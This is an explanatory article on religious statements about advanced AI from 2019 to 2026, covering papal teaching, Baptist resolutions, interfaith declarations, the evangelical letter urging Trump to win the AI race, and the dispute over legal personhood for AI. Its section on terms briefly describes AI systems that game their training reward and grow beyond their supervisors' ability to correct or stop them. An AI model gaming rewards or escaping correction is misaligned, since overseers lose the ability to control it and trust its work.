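# Religious statements on advanced AI, safety and the race between nations

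## What a religious statement on AI is, and whom it binds

A religious statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a public text in which a church, a religious leader or an interfaith group takes a position on how people should build, use and govern AI. Evangelical leaders in the United States issued an early one in 2019, and the number grew quickly from 2025. Some come from popes or Baptist conventions, and others are open letters that anyone can sign online. Nearly all rest on the belief that technology must serve human dignity. Religious leaders disagree about the competition to build the most powerful systems. A group of American evangelicals told President Trump that their country must win it. Some of the same evangelicals, along with other religious leaders, have asked for a ban on the competition's most ambitious goal. Pope Leo XIV rejects the idea of an armed contest altogether.

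### The AI terms behind the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a human expert. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary slightly between texts. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) describes AGI as a single system able to perform "any task within the scope of human intelligence". The journalist Billy Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, uses a stricter definition, AI that can do any task better than a human expert. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for a campaign against superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. These differences affect how much a proposed ban would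 stop, because a person who wants to prohibit superintelligence may have no objection to AGI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. Developers train large models by rewarding outputs that look good, rather than by writing the goals in directly. This can produce a system that is good at earning the reward without pursuing the goals its makers intended. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system is more capable than its supervisors, nobody may be able to correct or stop it. This fear is behind most of the religious statements that mention superintelligence.

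The AI race is the competition among states, above all the United States and China, and among companies to build the most powerful AI first. It makes alignment harder, since careful testing takes time and a rival that skips the tests gets ahead. Others argue that a country that stops to test may lose the lead to a worse government. Perrigo reported in 2025 that Trump had embraced the idea that the United States is racing China to AGI, and that his AI adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would endanger the American position.

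### Why so many came in 2025 and 2026

The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The Faith Dimension*, an inventory of religious work on AI up to February 2026, gives a rough idea of how fast that work has grown. It lists one item for 2019, a few for 2022 to 2024, and then twelve speeches and messages by Pope Leo alone between 10 May 2025 and 24 January 2026. The inventory probably overstates the growth somewhat, because recent texts are easier to find. Its opening list of fourteen bodies is entirely Christian, though further down it records Hindu, Sikh, Muslim and Buddhist efforts.

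The technology explains part of this. By 2025, according to Perrigo, the world's biggest technology companies all believed that AGI was possible. Theologians could once leave the subject to novelists, but companies were now making business plans around it. The new pope is another part of the explanation. Leo XIV, who took office in May 2025, said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII led the Church during the Industrial Revolution. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the signing date of his letter on AI as 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on the troubles of industrial society.

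People outside the churches, including some at AI companies, also wanted religious leaders to speak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against what it sees as the existential risk from advanced AI, passed the 2025 evangelical letter to journalists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that religious leaders met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI in New York at a first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. When Leo presented his encyclical, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah shared the platform. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), Olah admitted that AI developers work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked religious communities, among others, to push events in a better direction.

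With so many parties keen to have religion on their side, it helps to know for whom a given text speaks.

### Teaching from Rome

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches. Advisers may help with the draft, but the pope alone decides the text. The relevant encyclical here is *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Leo published on 25 May 2026.

Papal teaching on AI binds Catholics, but less strictly than outsiders often suppose. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) requires "religious submission of mind and will" to a pope's teaching on faith and morals even when he is not speaking *ex cathedra* (making a solemn and infallible definition). Infallible definitions cannot be changed or appealed, and ordinary papal teaching ranks below them. In First Things' *Re: Are Social Encyclicals Binding on Catholics?*, one contributor writes that a Catholic may admit a small chance that ordinary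 teaching is mistaken, but should presume that the Church is right.

The same writer warns that the question "is this encyclical binding?" is too crude, because any encyclical mixes statements of different authority. The Second Vatican Council named three signs of a pope's intention that help sort them: the character of the document, how often he repeats a doctrine and his manner of speaking. By those signs, Leo's insistence on the dignity of every person, which popes have taught repeatedly, binds a Catholic more strongly than his views on how tax systems should respond to automation. A Catholic economist could disagree with him about taxes and still accept the teaching on dignity behind his views.

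Later popes can develop such teaching or correct it, usually slowly. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, for example, Leo XIV asks pardon for the Church's record on slavery. Religion News Service notes that the Church did not fully denounce slavery until Leo XIII did so in the nineteenth century.

A pope also governs, and his orders work differently from his teaching. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), Leo set up a commission on AI the day after signing the encyclical, bringing together seven Vatican institutions. Those institutions have to take part, but no AI company or Catholic engineer working for one has received such an order.

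A curial document ranks below an encyclical and comes from the departments, or dicasteries, of the Curia, the Vatican's administration. *Antiqua et Nova* is a curial document written by two dicasteries, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, and four officials signed it two weeks later. Its authority depends on Francis's approval. The Vatican addressed the note especially to those who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped others would read it too. The dicasteries could revise it with a pope's consent, and a pope can supersede it on his own. Where the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* covers the same ground, it now has more authority than the note.

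### What an assembly's vote commits it to

Most Protestant churches have no office like the pope's, and many issue statements by vote. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023. Its churches send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting. The Baptist Paper's *How SBC resolutions work* (2021) explains that a Resolutions Committee finalizes the text. The messengers then vote on it.

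The vote binds nobody. According to the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings*, a resolution expresses only the views of the messengers present at that meeting. It does not allocate money or direct any agency, and it cannot govern a local church. The Kentucky Baptist Convention adds that a resolution does not bind later meetings, so messengers who change their minds need only pass another one. These limits reflect a Baptist conviction about what a church is. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution on the Autonomy of Baptist Churches* affirms that local churches and general Baptist bodies are autonomous, and that no other body can coerce the general bodies.

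The Pathway (2023) reports that a committee member named Sons explained the purpose of resolutions to messengers at the 2023 meeting. The best ones, Sons said, "seek to state Southern Baptist opinion and not shape Southern Baptist opinion". This claims more than the Alabama board allows. The two descriptions agree only to the extent that the messengers resemble the Baptists who stayed at home, and people who travel to a denominational meeting are probably more committed than most. A resolution is therefore good evidence of what committed Southern Baptists will support in public, but weaker evidence about the rest.

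Other assemblies have different powers. The G20 Interfaith Forum records that the Episcopal Church's General Convention created a task force on AI by a vote in 2024.

### Letters and declarations that people sign

Whoever drafts an open letter settles its wording, and everyone else can sign or decline. The letter binds only its signers, and only in the sense that others can hold them to their word. It has no procedure for amendment. A signer who has second thoughts can withdraw or sign something else.

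The letter to President Trump of 21 May 2025 shows how loose the form of a religious statement can be. Perrigo reported it as the work of two ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which carries the letter, now lists about thirty names and has a form for adding more. The opening line is written on behalf of "Christian leaders of the USA", but the signers include the head of a denomination, a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father".

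An interfaith declaration is similar, except that its signers come from more than one religion. Whoever convenes the meeting has a large say in the text and the guest list. Christian and Jewish leaders signed one such declaration, the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, in Rome on 23 October 2025. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names the American Security Foundation as host. No assembly has authority over both religions to ratify or amend the statement.

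Participants' own organisations can confuse these texts. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), was among the signers in Rome. Kim (2026) writes in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that he signed a Joint Statement, but the NAE reported that participants signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, an older text from a Vatican academy. Kim's account matches Christian Daily's, so "Joint Statement" is the safer name.

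Where a statement is signed can also mislead readers about its authority. Kim and the others signed theirs at the Vatican, but that did not make it Catholic teaching. Nor is a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that came out of an assembly of Nobel laureates in July 2026 Catholic teaching, since hosting an event lends it prestige but does not mean the host adopts the resulting text. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the Vatican hosted the assembly in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, and that the participants presented it as putting Leo's encyclical into practice.

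Some declarations are secular, and religious bodies endorse them alongside trade unions, campaign groups and scientists. The organisers control the wording and can revise it if they are willing to lose endorsers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists organisations and individuals separately. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association are listed as organisations. Kim is listed with his title among the individuals, but his association is not among the organisations. A listed organisation has committed itself, although the list does not show whether its board voted or its president just filled in the form. The commitment need not cover every clause. The Project Liberty Institute, a secular endorser, attached a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

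### If the head of a church signs, has the church spoken?

Doug Clay signed the letter to Trump as General Superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The letter contains the sentence "We must win" about the AI race. Do the Assemblies of God hold that view?

Clay's signature could arguably be taken to represent the Assemblies of God, since he leads the denomination and his title is there to lend weight. Four other signers on the Future of Life Institute page list a post or ordination in the church, and one of them, Robert Ketterling, signs as an Executive Presbyter. A president who read the list would reasonably conclude that the church was sympathetic to the letter.

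The page lists names and titles but records no vote by any body. Titles identify the signers. Another signer gives her job as a product manager at GE Aerospace, and nobody would infer from this that the company has a religious position on AI. Agreement among five ministers likewise doesn't show that their denomination holds the view. That would take a decision by a body with the authority to speak for the denomination, or at least the denomination's own name among the signatories.

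The Southern Baptists are a harder case because their convention's president and its ethics agency both backed the evangelical principles of 2019. J. D. Greear, then president, was one of about 65 initial endorsers, and Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported that the agency released the text. The convention's messengers did not vote on AI until four years later. Until then, a writer could fairly say that Southern Baptist leaders supported the principles, but not that the convention had adopted them.

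A leader's signature shows what the leader thinks. It also suggests that the leader expects church members to tolerate the statement, since few people in such posts sign things their congregations would hate. Unlike other leaders, the pope holds an office that lets him teach for his church without a vote, but his advisers have no such power. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported, but his signature committed neither the pope nor the Catholic Church.

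### The main statements, 2019 to 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence came out in October 2025, although the organiser's web page for it is dated 27 March 2026. The G20 Interfaith Forum's February inventory already mentions a Sikh signer.

- **11 April 2019:** evangelical statement of principles on AI, signed by individuals.
- **28 February 2020:** Rome Call for AI Ethics, from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life and its first partners.
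- **June 2023:** Southern Baptist Convention resolution on AI and emerging technologies.
- **June 2023:** World Council of Churches statement of concern about unregulated AI, from its Central Committee.
- **February 2024:** Church of England motion on AI, in its General Synod.
- **28 January 2025:** *Antiqua et Nova*, a curial document.
- **21 May 2025:** evangelical open letter to President Trump.
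- **22 October 2025:** Statement on Superintelligence, a secular call for a conditional ban, with religious signers.
- **23 October 2025:** Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, an interfaith declaration, in Rome.
- **March 2026:** Pro-Human AI Declaration, a secular text with religious endorsers.
- **25 May 2026:** *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical.
- **16 July 2026:** Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, from an assembly of Nobel laureates with the Vatican as host.

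## Human dignity and the image of God

In the first chapter of Genesis, which Jews and Christians read as scripture, God makes human beings in his own image. Believers have long taken this to mean that every person has a worth that no government or employer gave them or can take away. Religious statements on AI call this worth human dignity. A few chapters later, God forbids murder because he made human beings in his image.

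Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, explains that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of a god, which helped to justify their power. Genesis was startling because it gave this royal title to everyone, men and women, slaves and rulers. On this view, people don't earn their dignity by being clever or useful, so they keep it if they fall ill, lose their jobs or find that a machine does their work better.

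Genesis does not explain what the image of God consists of. Theologians have given three main answers: a capacity such as reason, a role such as looking after the earth, or a relationship with God. The choice among them had little practical importance for most of history, because nothing else on earth could reason like a person, but it matters much more if a machine can.

### Three readings, and a machine that can reason

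The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas found the image of God mainly in the human mind and its power to know and love God. In a common but cruder version of this view, the image is reason itself, because reason separates people from animals. If a machine could reason as well as a person, then either the machine would also bear the image or reason alone would not be enough. The cruder version had problems long before computers, because newborn babies cannot reason and people with advanced dementia have lost much of the ability, yet the churches insist that both have full dignity.

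One way to defend the capacity reading is to deny that machines really reason. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, argues that AI systems predict words without comprehending them, and that models that work step by step only appear to think. Many AI researchers would dispute this. Resting human worth on this claim is also risky, because every more capable model reopens the question. Aquinas's view allows a better defence. He thought that a rational soul belongs to human nature, so an infant has one before she can use it. This view includes the infant and excludes the machine, but it rests human worth on the soul instead of on reasoning, and no test of reasoning could show who has a soul.

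The role reading starts from what God does next in Genesis, which is to give the first humans dominion over the other creatures. On this reading, the image is an office. People represent God on earth and look after it for him, much as a governor represents a king in a distant province. Kim's history of the royal title fits this reading well. A machine might manage a fishery or a power grid better than any human, but competence doesn't confer an office. People can, however, abandon an office by letting somebody else do all the work, as government ministers would if they adopted whatever policies a machine recommended. The role reading therefore gives believers a reason to demand human control however capable machines become.

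Karl Barth, the twentieth-century Swiss theologian, located the image of God in relationship: God addresses human beings as "you", they can answer, and they relate to each other in the same way. Chatbots seem to threaten this reading, since they already hold conversations, and people may one day accept a robot as a friend. If the image were a skill at relating, a machine could acquire it, and the relationship reading would be no different from the capacity reading. But if the relationship exists because God chose to begin it, engineers can't produce it. That makes the reading very hard for technology to undermine, though a legislator who doesn't believe in God can't check it. Believers can't prove that God would never address a machine either, and can only reply that they have no reason to expect it.

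Religious groups writing about AI have mostly avoided basing dignity on reasoning ability alone. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which lists 97 signatories, directly denies that artificial systems' intelligence gives them the same moral worth as humans.

### How churches have used the idea

The American evangelicals who issued the 2019 principles relied mainly on the role reading. Their text has twelve articles, each pairing affirmations with denials. According to Christianity Today, they denied that any technology should take over the "dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. From this they concluded that God will judge only human beings, both for what they do and for what their tools do, so nobody can hand moral responsibility to an AI. On this view, a doctor may take a system's advice but remains responsible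 for the decision.

The drafters applied this denial to any AI "that will ever be created" and added that AI will never equal human beings in worth. They never based human worth on capability, so no advance in capability could count against their position, but this also gives a doubter little to argue with. Some early readers wanted more about practice. David Brenner, of the group AI and Faith, found the text strong in theology and weaker on the problems that current technology raises. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed it before publication, thought it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. Parker's criticism matters for the AI race because the race depends on what companies and governments do to get ahead, and a doctrine about what machines are has little bearing on that. The articles do condemn some conduct, including manipulative data collection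 and the use of AI for sexual pleasure. They also deny that a person's informed consent justifies every use of that person's data.

In a June 2023 resolution, Southern Baptist messengers called for human dignity to be central to any principles or regulations for AI, and asked leaders in government and industry to develop the technology with great care. Like the evangelicals of 2019, they wanted Christians to help shape AI early rather than react after it had changed their communities. The resolution makes dignity a test for law as well as for private conduct, but does not name a law that would fail it.

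*Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note by two Vatican dicasteries, has the fullest comparison of human and machine intelligence. It points out that engineers call a machine intelligent if it does tasks that would take intelligence in a person. In the Catholic account, human intelligence is also a grasp of truth, and it belongs to someone with a body who loves other people and seeks God. The note therefore calls AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. The dicasteries worry most that anyone who treats human and machine intelligence as equivalent will start to value people for the work they can do, and that an unborn child or an unconscious patient will then seem to be worth very little. They hold that a person's worth rests on God's act of creation, whatever the person can or can't do.

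The claim that machines lack real understanding could turn out to be wrong. The claim that human worth never depended on performance is much safer, because it would hold even if machines did understand. A Catholic who came to believe that some AI systems do understand could give up the first claim and keep the second.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles in March 2024 for its own use of AI. Most are practical rules: people should know when they are dealing with an AI, personal information must stay safe, and staff should check what the systems produce. The theological one, on spiritual connection, allows AI to support the connection between God and his children but not to replace it. Latter-day Saints mean "children" more literally than most Christians do, because they believe that each person is a spirit child of heavenly parents. On this view, the image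 of God is close to a family resemblance, and software can't become part of the family by becoming more capable. The principles don't address the conduct of governments or AI companies.

### The Rome Joint Statement and the Athens meeting

Gerrit W. Gong, one of the Latter-day Saints' twelve apostles, went to Rome in October 2025 for a two-day summit on AI ethics convened by the American Security Foundation. Deseret News (2025) reported about forty participants, most of them leaders or scholars from Christian and Jewish organisations. They met to agree on the Joint Statement. Christian Daily dates the signing to 23 October, but it was probably Wednesday the 22nd, the date Deseret News gives for its photographs of people signing at the Chancellery Palace, a Vatican property in Rome.

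Besides Kim, the signers included the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Gabriel Salguero, and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, an organisation concerned with Christian faith and science. The Jewish signers included Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty. Several Catholics also took part in the summit, among them the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame.

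The signers start from the belief that God made all people in his image. They connect this with a capacity to create alongside God and a responsibility to steer the world, which combines the capacity and role readings. They cite the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights so that readers who reject Genesis can reach much the same conclusion another way. Their five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. They also want independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children and other vulnerable people.

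Most secular codes of AI ethics would include the first four principles, and a company might adopt them for purely commercial reasons. The belief in dignity matters more to the demand for human control. The signers complain that AI systems that people treat as authorities are subordinating human judgement, and they say AI can serve humanity only by "remaining a tool for humans". They refuse to worship AI "no matter its achievements". They also want no one to develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public.

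The demand for "human control" leaves open which humans should have it. Participants at the summit rejected the common defence that AI is just another neutral technology, arguing that its designers are not neutral. If they are right, it matters a great deal who is in control. A system that perfectly obeyed one company or government would be under human control and could still do terrible things to everyone else's dignity.

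At the summit, Gong also presented a plan for computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities to build a tool that checks how accurately AI models reflect religious faith. Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, compared it to a consumer seal of approval and expected many models to get an F at first. The tool would measure something narrower than respect for human dignity, since a model could describe every religion fairly and still manipulate a lonely teenager.

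Kim writes that the group met again in Athens in late May 2026 and invited other faith leaders to help develop and apply the ethical language agreed in Rome. The organisers had planned Rome as the first of three meetings. Kim sees the statement as only a beginning and wants religious communities to have a real part in policymaking. Kim says regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". This is hard to reconcile with the red line on superintelligence that Kim had signed, which would stop one kind of development until its conditions were met.

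### "Against Personhood for AI"

In December 2026, during a dispute about company law, the Faith Family Technology Network released an open letter called "Against Personhood for AI". The journalist Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* that the network dates from 2025 and is sponsored by the Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation in Virginia. She summarises the letter's three claims: that an AI's imitation of human traits is no basis for personhood, that AI systems are "made, not born", and that they are not persons with rights.

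The theology behind these claims is brief. According to Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting ‘AI personhood’* (2026), the signers trace personhood, "in many of our traditions", to an immortal soul or a divinely inspired breath of life. The breath comes from Genesis 2, where God forms Adam from dust and breathes life into him. By the Bible's own account, Adam was made and not born, so being made can't disqualify something from being a person, and the argument has to rest on the breath. This puts the letter close to the relationship reading, in which worth comes from something God does. Believers can hold that view however well machines reason, but a court could not use it to decide a case.

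Catholic World Report counted nearly 150 signers, while Crossmap News' *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) gave more than 200, so the list was probably still growing. Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI* reports that fifteen Catholic bishops signed, including Archbishops Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco and James Golka of Denver, and Bishop Michael Olson of Fort Worth, who sits on the US bishops' AI task force. Carozza, who attended the Rome summit and co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, also signed. InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) lists Protestants, Jews, Muslims and senior people from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the signers. The bishops signed as individuals. Their national conference has written separately to Congress, in a letter that USCCB's *U.S.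 Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* describes as grounded in human dignity.

The signers object to proposals in Delaware and Argentina for companies that AI would run. Delaware's would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the state's private partners. An AI agent would manage the company day to day. The company could own property, take on debts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It would have a single owner, who would not be liable for its debts unless the owner gave it too little capital or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The experiment would last 30 months, under a committee that includes the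 Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that legislators would probably receive the bill in 2027.

Argentina's plan goes further by proposing a "non-human corporation." Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, explains that it could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. Even its most autonomous form would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. President Javier Milei sent the bill to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). It was in committee in late September, when Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, quoted critics who thought it irresponsible and dangerous.

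### Does a legal person have moral worth?

An obvious objection to the letter is that companies are already legal persons, and nobody thinks this gives them souls. Legal personhood lets a company own things, make contracts and answer for itself in court. Churches use it too. The Archdiocese of San Francisco, which Cordileone leads, is a type of legal person called a corporation sole. Ehrett, whose paper the Institute for Family Studies published eight months before the letter, notes that older British law gave corporate personhood in its full sense only to government and church bodies. The law treated churches as legal persons long before anyone proposed an AIC, and this did not affect the doctrine of the image of God.

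The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), supports the objection. The committee would admit applicants based on their capital, testing plans and customer protections, and would not have to decide whether an AI agent thinks or feels. An applicant would also have to swear that it can terminate the agent, which would be a monstrous condition if the agent had a right to life. The bill would give rights to a company and treat the AI as equipment. Delaware could pass it without contradicting any of the letter's three claims.

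Ehrett answers that legal rights spread. American business corporations once had only the powers in their charters, but after a series of decisions, above all the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling of 2010, they can claim broad rights to free speech. When parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of their teenage child, the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech even when the speaker is not human. The judge, Anne Conway, declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech but left the question open. This history is a fair reason to be cautious about new kinds of legal person, but a weaker reason to reject AICs in particular, since AI companies can make the Character.AI argument under existing law. Ehrett's long-term remedy is for courts to tie free speech more closely to human beings, which would limit ordinary companies as well.

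The letter's argument is stronger against people who would give AI rights because of its abilities. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has suggested that a sentient AI might deserve rights like those of humans or corporations. Ehrett compares her suggestion with a New York case in which lawyers for two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, argued that the animals' self-awareness and social lives made them legal persons. The court rejected the argument because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Babies can't bear legal duties either, but Ehrett finds a further premise under the ruling, that law concerns members of the human community, which includes babies. The judges reached the same position as Aquinas on the infant's soul without using theology, since both relied on the kind of being rather than the individual's abilities.

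Ehrett then argues that if lawmakers based personhood on intelligence, personhood would come in degrees, as intelligence does, and people with intellectual disabilities would have less of it. The letter's signers make the same point. It is their best argument, and an atheist can accept it. It does not apply to Delaware, however, where nobody would measure the agent's intelligence.

On liability, the signers also fear that AI personhood would excuse companies from responsibility for their products. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the reverse, because a legal entity gives an injured person a definite party to sue. The European Parliament had a similar aim in 2017 when it suggested giving advanced robots the status of "electronic persons". *Tool or Colleague?* reports that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter opposing the idea.

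Both sides have a point. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets causes $5 million of losses. The victims know whom to sue and can collect the $1 million, but they lose the other $4 million unless they can show that the owner underfunded the company or broke the law on purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that this limit on owners' liability is the incentive for firms to take part, and compared it to the protection owners have in any limited liability company. Jenkins (2026), writing for corporate lawyers, asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Victims would gain more from a high capital requirement than from a law declaring that AI is not a person.

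### What dignity settles and what it leaves open

For those who accept that humans are made in the image of God, a machine's success does not reduce anyone's worth. It also follows that humans remain responsible for what they build and what they let it do, and that no one may treat a person as worthless because a machine is cheaper.

Denying that AI systems are persons does not settle what people owe them. InfoVaticana reports that the signers of "Against Personhood for AI" would give AI systems the respect due to other artefacts. But many things have a moral status between that of an artefact and that of a person. Most Christians think it wrong to torture a dog, although they don't believe that dogs bear the image of God. If an AI system could suffer, cruelty would harm it even if it were not a person.

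The premise also doesn't directly settle policy questions, even those whose answers now seem obvious. The Southern Baptist Convention began in 1845 in a dispute over whether slaveholders could be missionaries, and the people who defended slavery had read Genesis too. With AI, the disagreement is largely about facts. Concern for human dignity can lead a believer who expects a hostile government to use powerful AI to watch and coerce millions of people to want a freer country to develop it first, while the same concern can lead a believer who expects that nobody will be able to control the most powerful systems to want no country to build them.

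Some people have endorsed parts of both positions. Moore helped write the letter that urged President Trump to win the AI race. Perrigo quotes a warning in the same letter about the spiritual implications of creating an intelligence that may surpass human abilities. Five months after the letter, Moore signed a statement in Rome that set a red line at superintelligence.

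## The 2025 evangelical letter: win the race, but keep control

*Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership* is an open letter of about 600 words that a group of Christian leaders addressed to President Trump on 21 May 2025. The signers want the United States to win the AI race, but they want nobody to build machines that humans can't control. Whether a country can do both depends on what winning would involve, which the signers never define.

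### What the signers told Trump

The signers begin by calling Trump "the AI President" and writing that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" so that he can guide AI. Providence is the belief that God directs history, including the rise of rulers. The signers obviously mean it as a compliment, though it isn't always one, since in the Bible God also raises up Pharaoh and uses Nebuchadnezzar, who destroyed Jerusalem.

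Near the end of the letter, the signers add that the Lord has positioned Trump for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which a Jewish queen of Persia learns of a plot to massacre her people. Her cousin Mordecai suggests that she may have become queen for exactly this moment. In the same speech, he warns her that if she keeps silent, help will come from somewhere else and she will die. The signers use the phrase to honour Trump but leave out the warning, which presents Esther's role as a duty she could fail to carry out.

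The letter says AI offers great promise but also potential peril, especially as AGI approaches. Its evidence comes mainly from the technology industry. It cites Elon Musk, described as a friend, on the risk of massive suffering, Bill Gates on mass unemployment and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the end of the world. It says Altman finds it "plausible" that AI will end the world, which is slightly weaker than his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely" do so, as quoted in Business Report's *Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders* (2025). The letter also mentions Pope Leo, who had explained his choice of name to the cardinals eleven days earlier.

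After the warnings, they reassure Trump that they are pro-science and in favour of economic growth. They say they use the latest tools in their own ministries and want the AI revolution to speed up "responsibly" rather than slow down. Their one institutional request is for Trump to convene an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They want people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern is not commercial to take part.

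Immediately after asking the president to bring ethicists into AI policy, the signers assure him that they are not encouraging the United States to do anything except win the race. They write that "there is no alternative" and that "we must win." The passage opens with "To be clear", as they seem to expect him to suspect a plan to slow AI down.

The letter's next sentence qualifies this by saying that victory must not come at any cost. The letter supports the country quickly developing powerful tools for medicine and other practical work, but rejects "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". It adds that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary. It names no tradition, and the Bible is less clear on the point than the letter suggests. In Genesis, Adam tends the garden before he sins, but exhausting labour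 is part of his punishment.

The signers ask for no law, licence or safety test, and for no agreement with any other country. They never mention China.

### Moore, Rodriguez and a growing list

Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez led the effort. Moore was then president of the Congress of Christian Leaders and had founded the public relations firm Kairos. Perrigo reports that Moore served on Trump's evangelical executive board during Trump's first run for president. Rodriguez is president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and pastor of New Season, a megachurch in Sacramento, and he spoke at Trump's inauguration in 2017. According to NewsBusters' *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025), both men have advised Republican and Democratic White Houses.

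The day before the letter came out, Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and usually regard alarmists as their opponents.

The best-known other signers are Doug Clay of the Assemblies of God and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors. Five signers, including Rodriguez, hold posts in his Hispanic conference, so some signers probably came through his network. Ted Peters is an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union, and Scott Cleland worked on international communications policy in the administration of George H. W. Bush. One signer is a Latter-day Saint who works for an AI organisation. At least two seem to live outside the "USA" named in the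 letter's opening line. One founded a French website on digital ethics, and the other belongs to an education network in Busia County, Kenya.

Press reports differ on how many people signed. Perrigo mentioned only the two leaders. NewsBusters counted a dozen signers on the day of publication, and The Christian Post also gave about a dozen. *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership* (Parks, 2025), a Fox News article, gave 18 as of 1 June. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute page listed 32. These figures can all be right, because Moore and Rodriguez kept the list open and invited leaders of any faith to join it. The list is alphabetical after the first four names, so it doesn't show who signed in May and who joined later. The 32 include people who signed after the letter went to Trump in May 2025, and not all of these later signers were leaders or evangelicals.

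### What would count as winning?

Moore came close to defining what winning the race would mean in his interview with The Christian Post. He said America has to move faster than any other country so that it and its allies "dominate this new age". This describes speed and power, but not when the race would be over.

A month after the letter, Beall (2025) testified at a House of Representatives hearing that the United States was in two races with China. One is for commercial dominance, which brings economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The other is to superintelligence, which Beall called unprecedented and harder to grasp. The letter's signers write about a single race, which makes their position look more consistent than it may be.

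If winning means having the most users and making the most money, American companies could win without building anything smarter than its makers, so the signers' limit would barely restrict them at first. But winning this way could still lead to the loss of work that the signers fear. A business will usually pay more for a system that does an accountant's whole job than for one that helps the accountant, and the company that sells the most of these systems brings a world without work closer. Companies would also have a reason to sell systems that need little supervision, because supervision costs money, so human control could decline gradually without anyone deciding to give it up.

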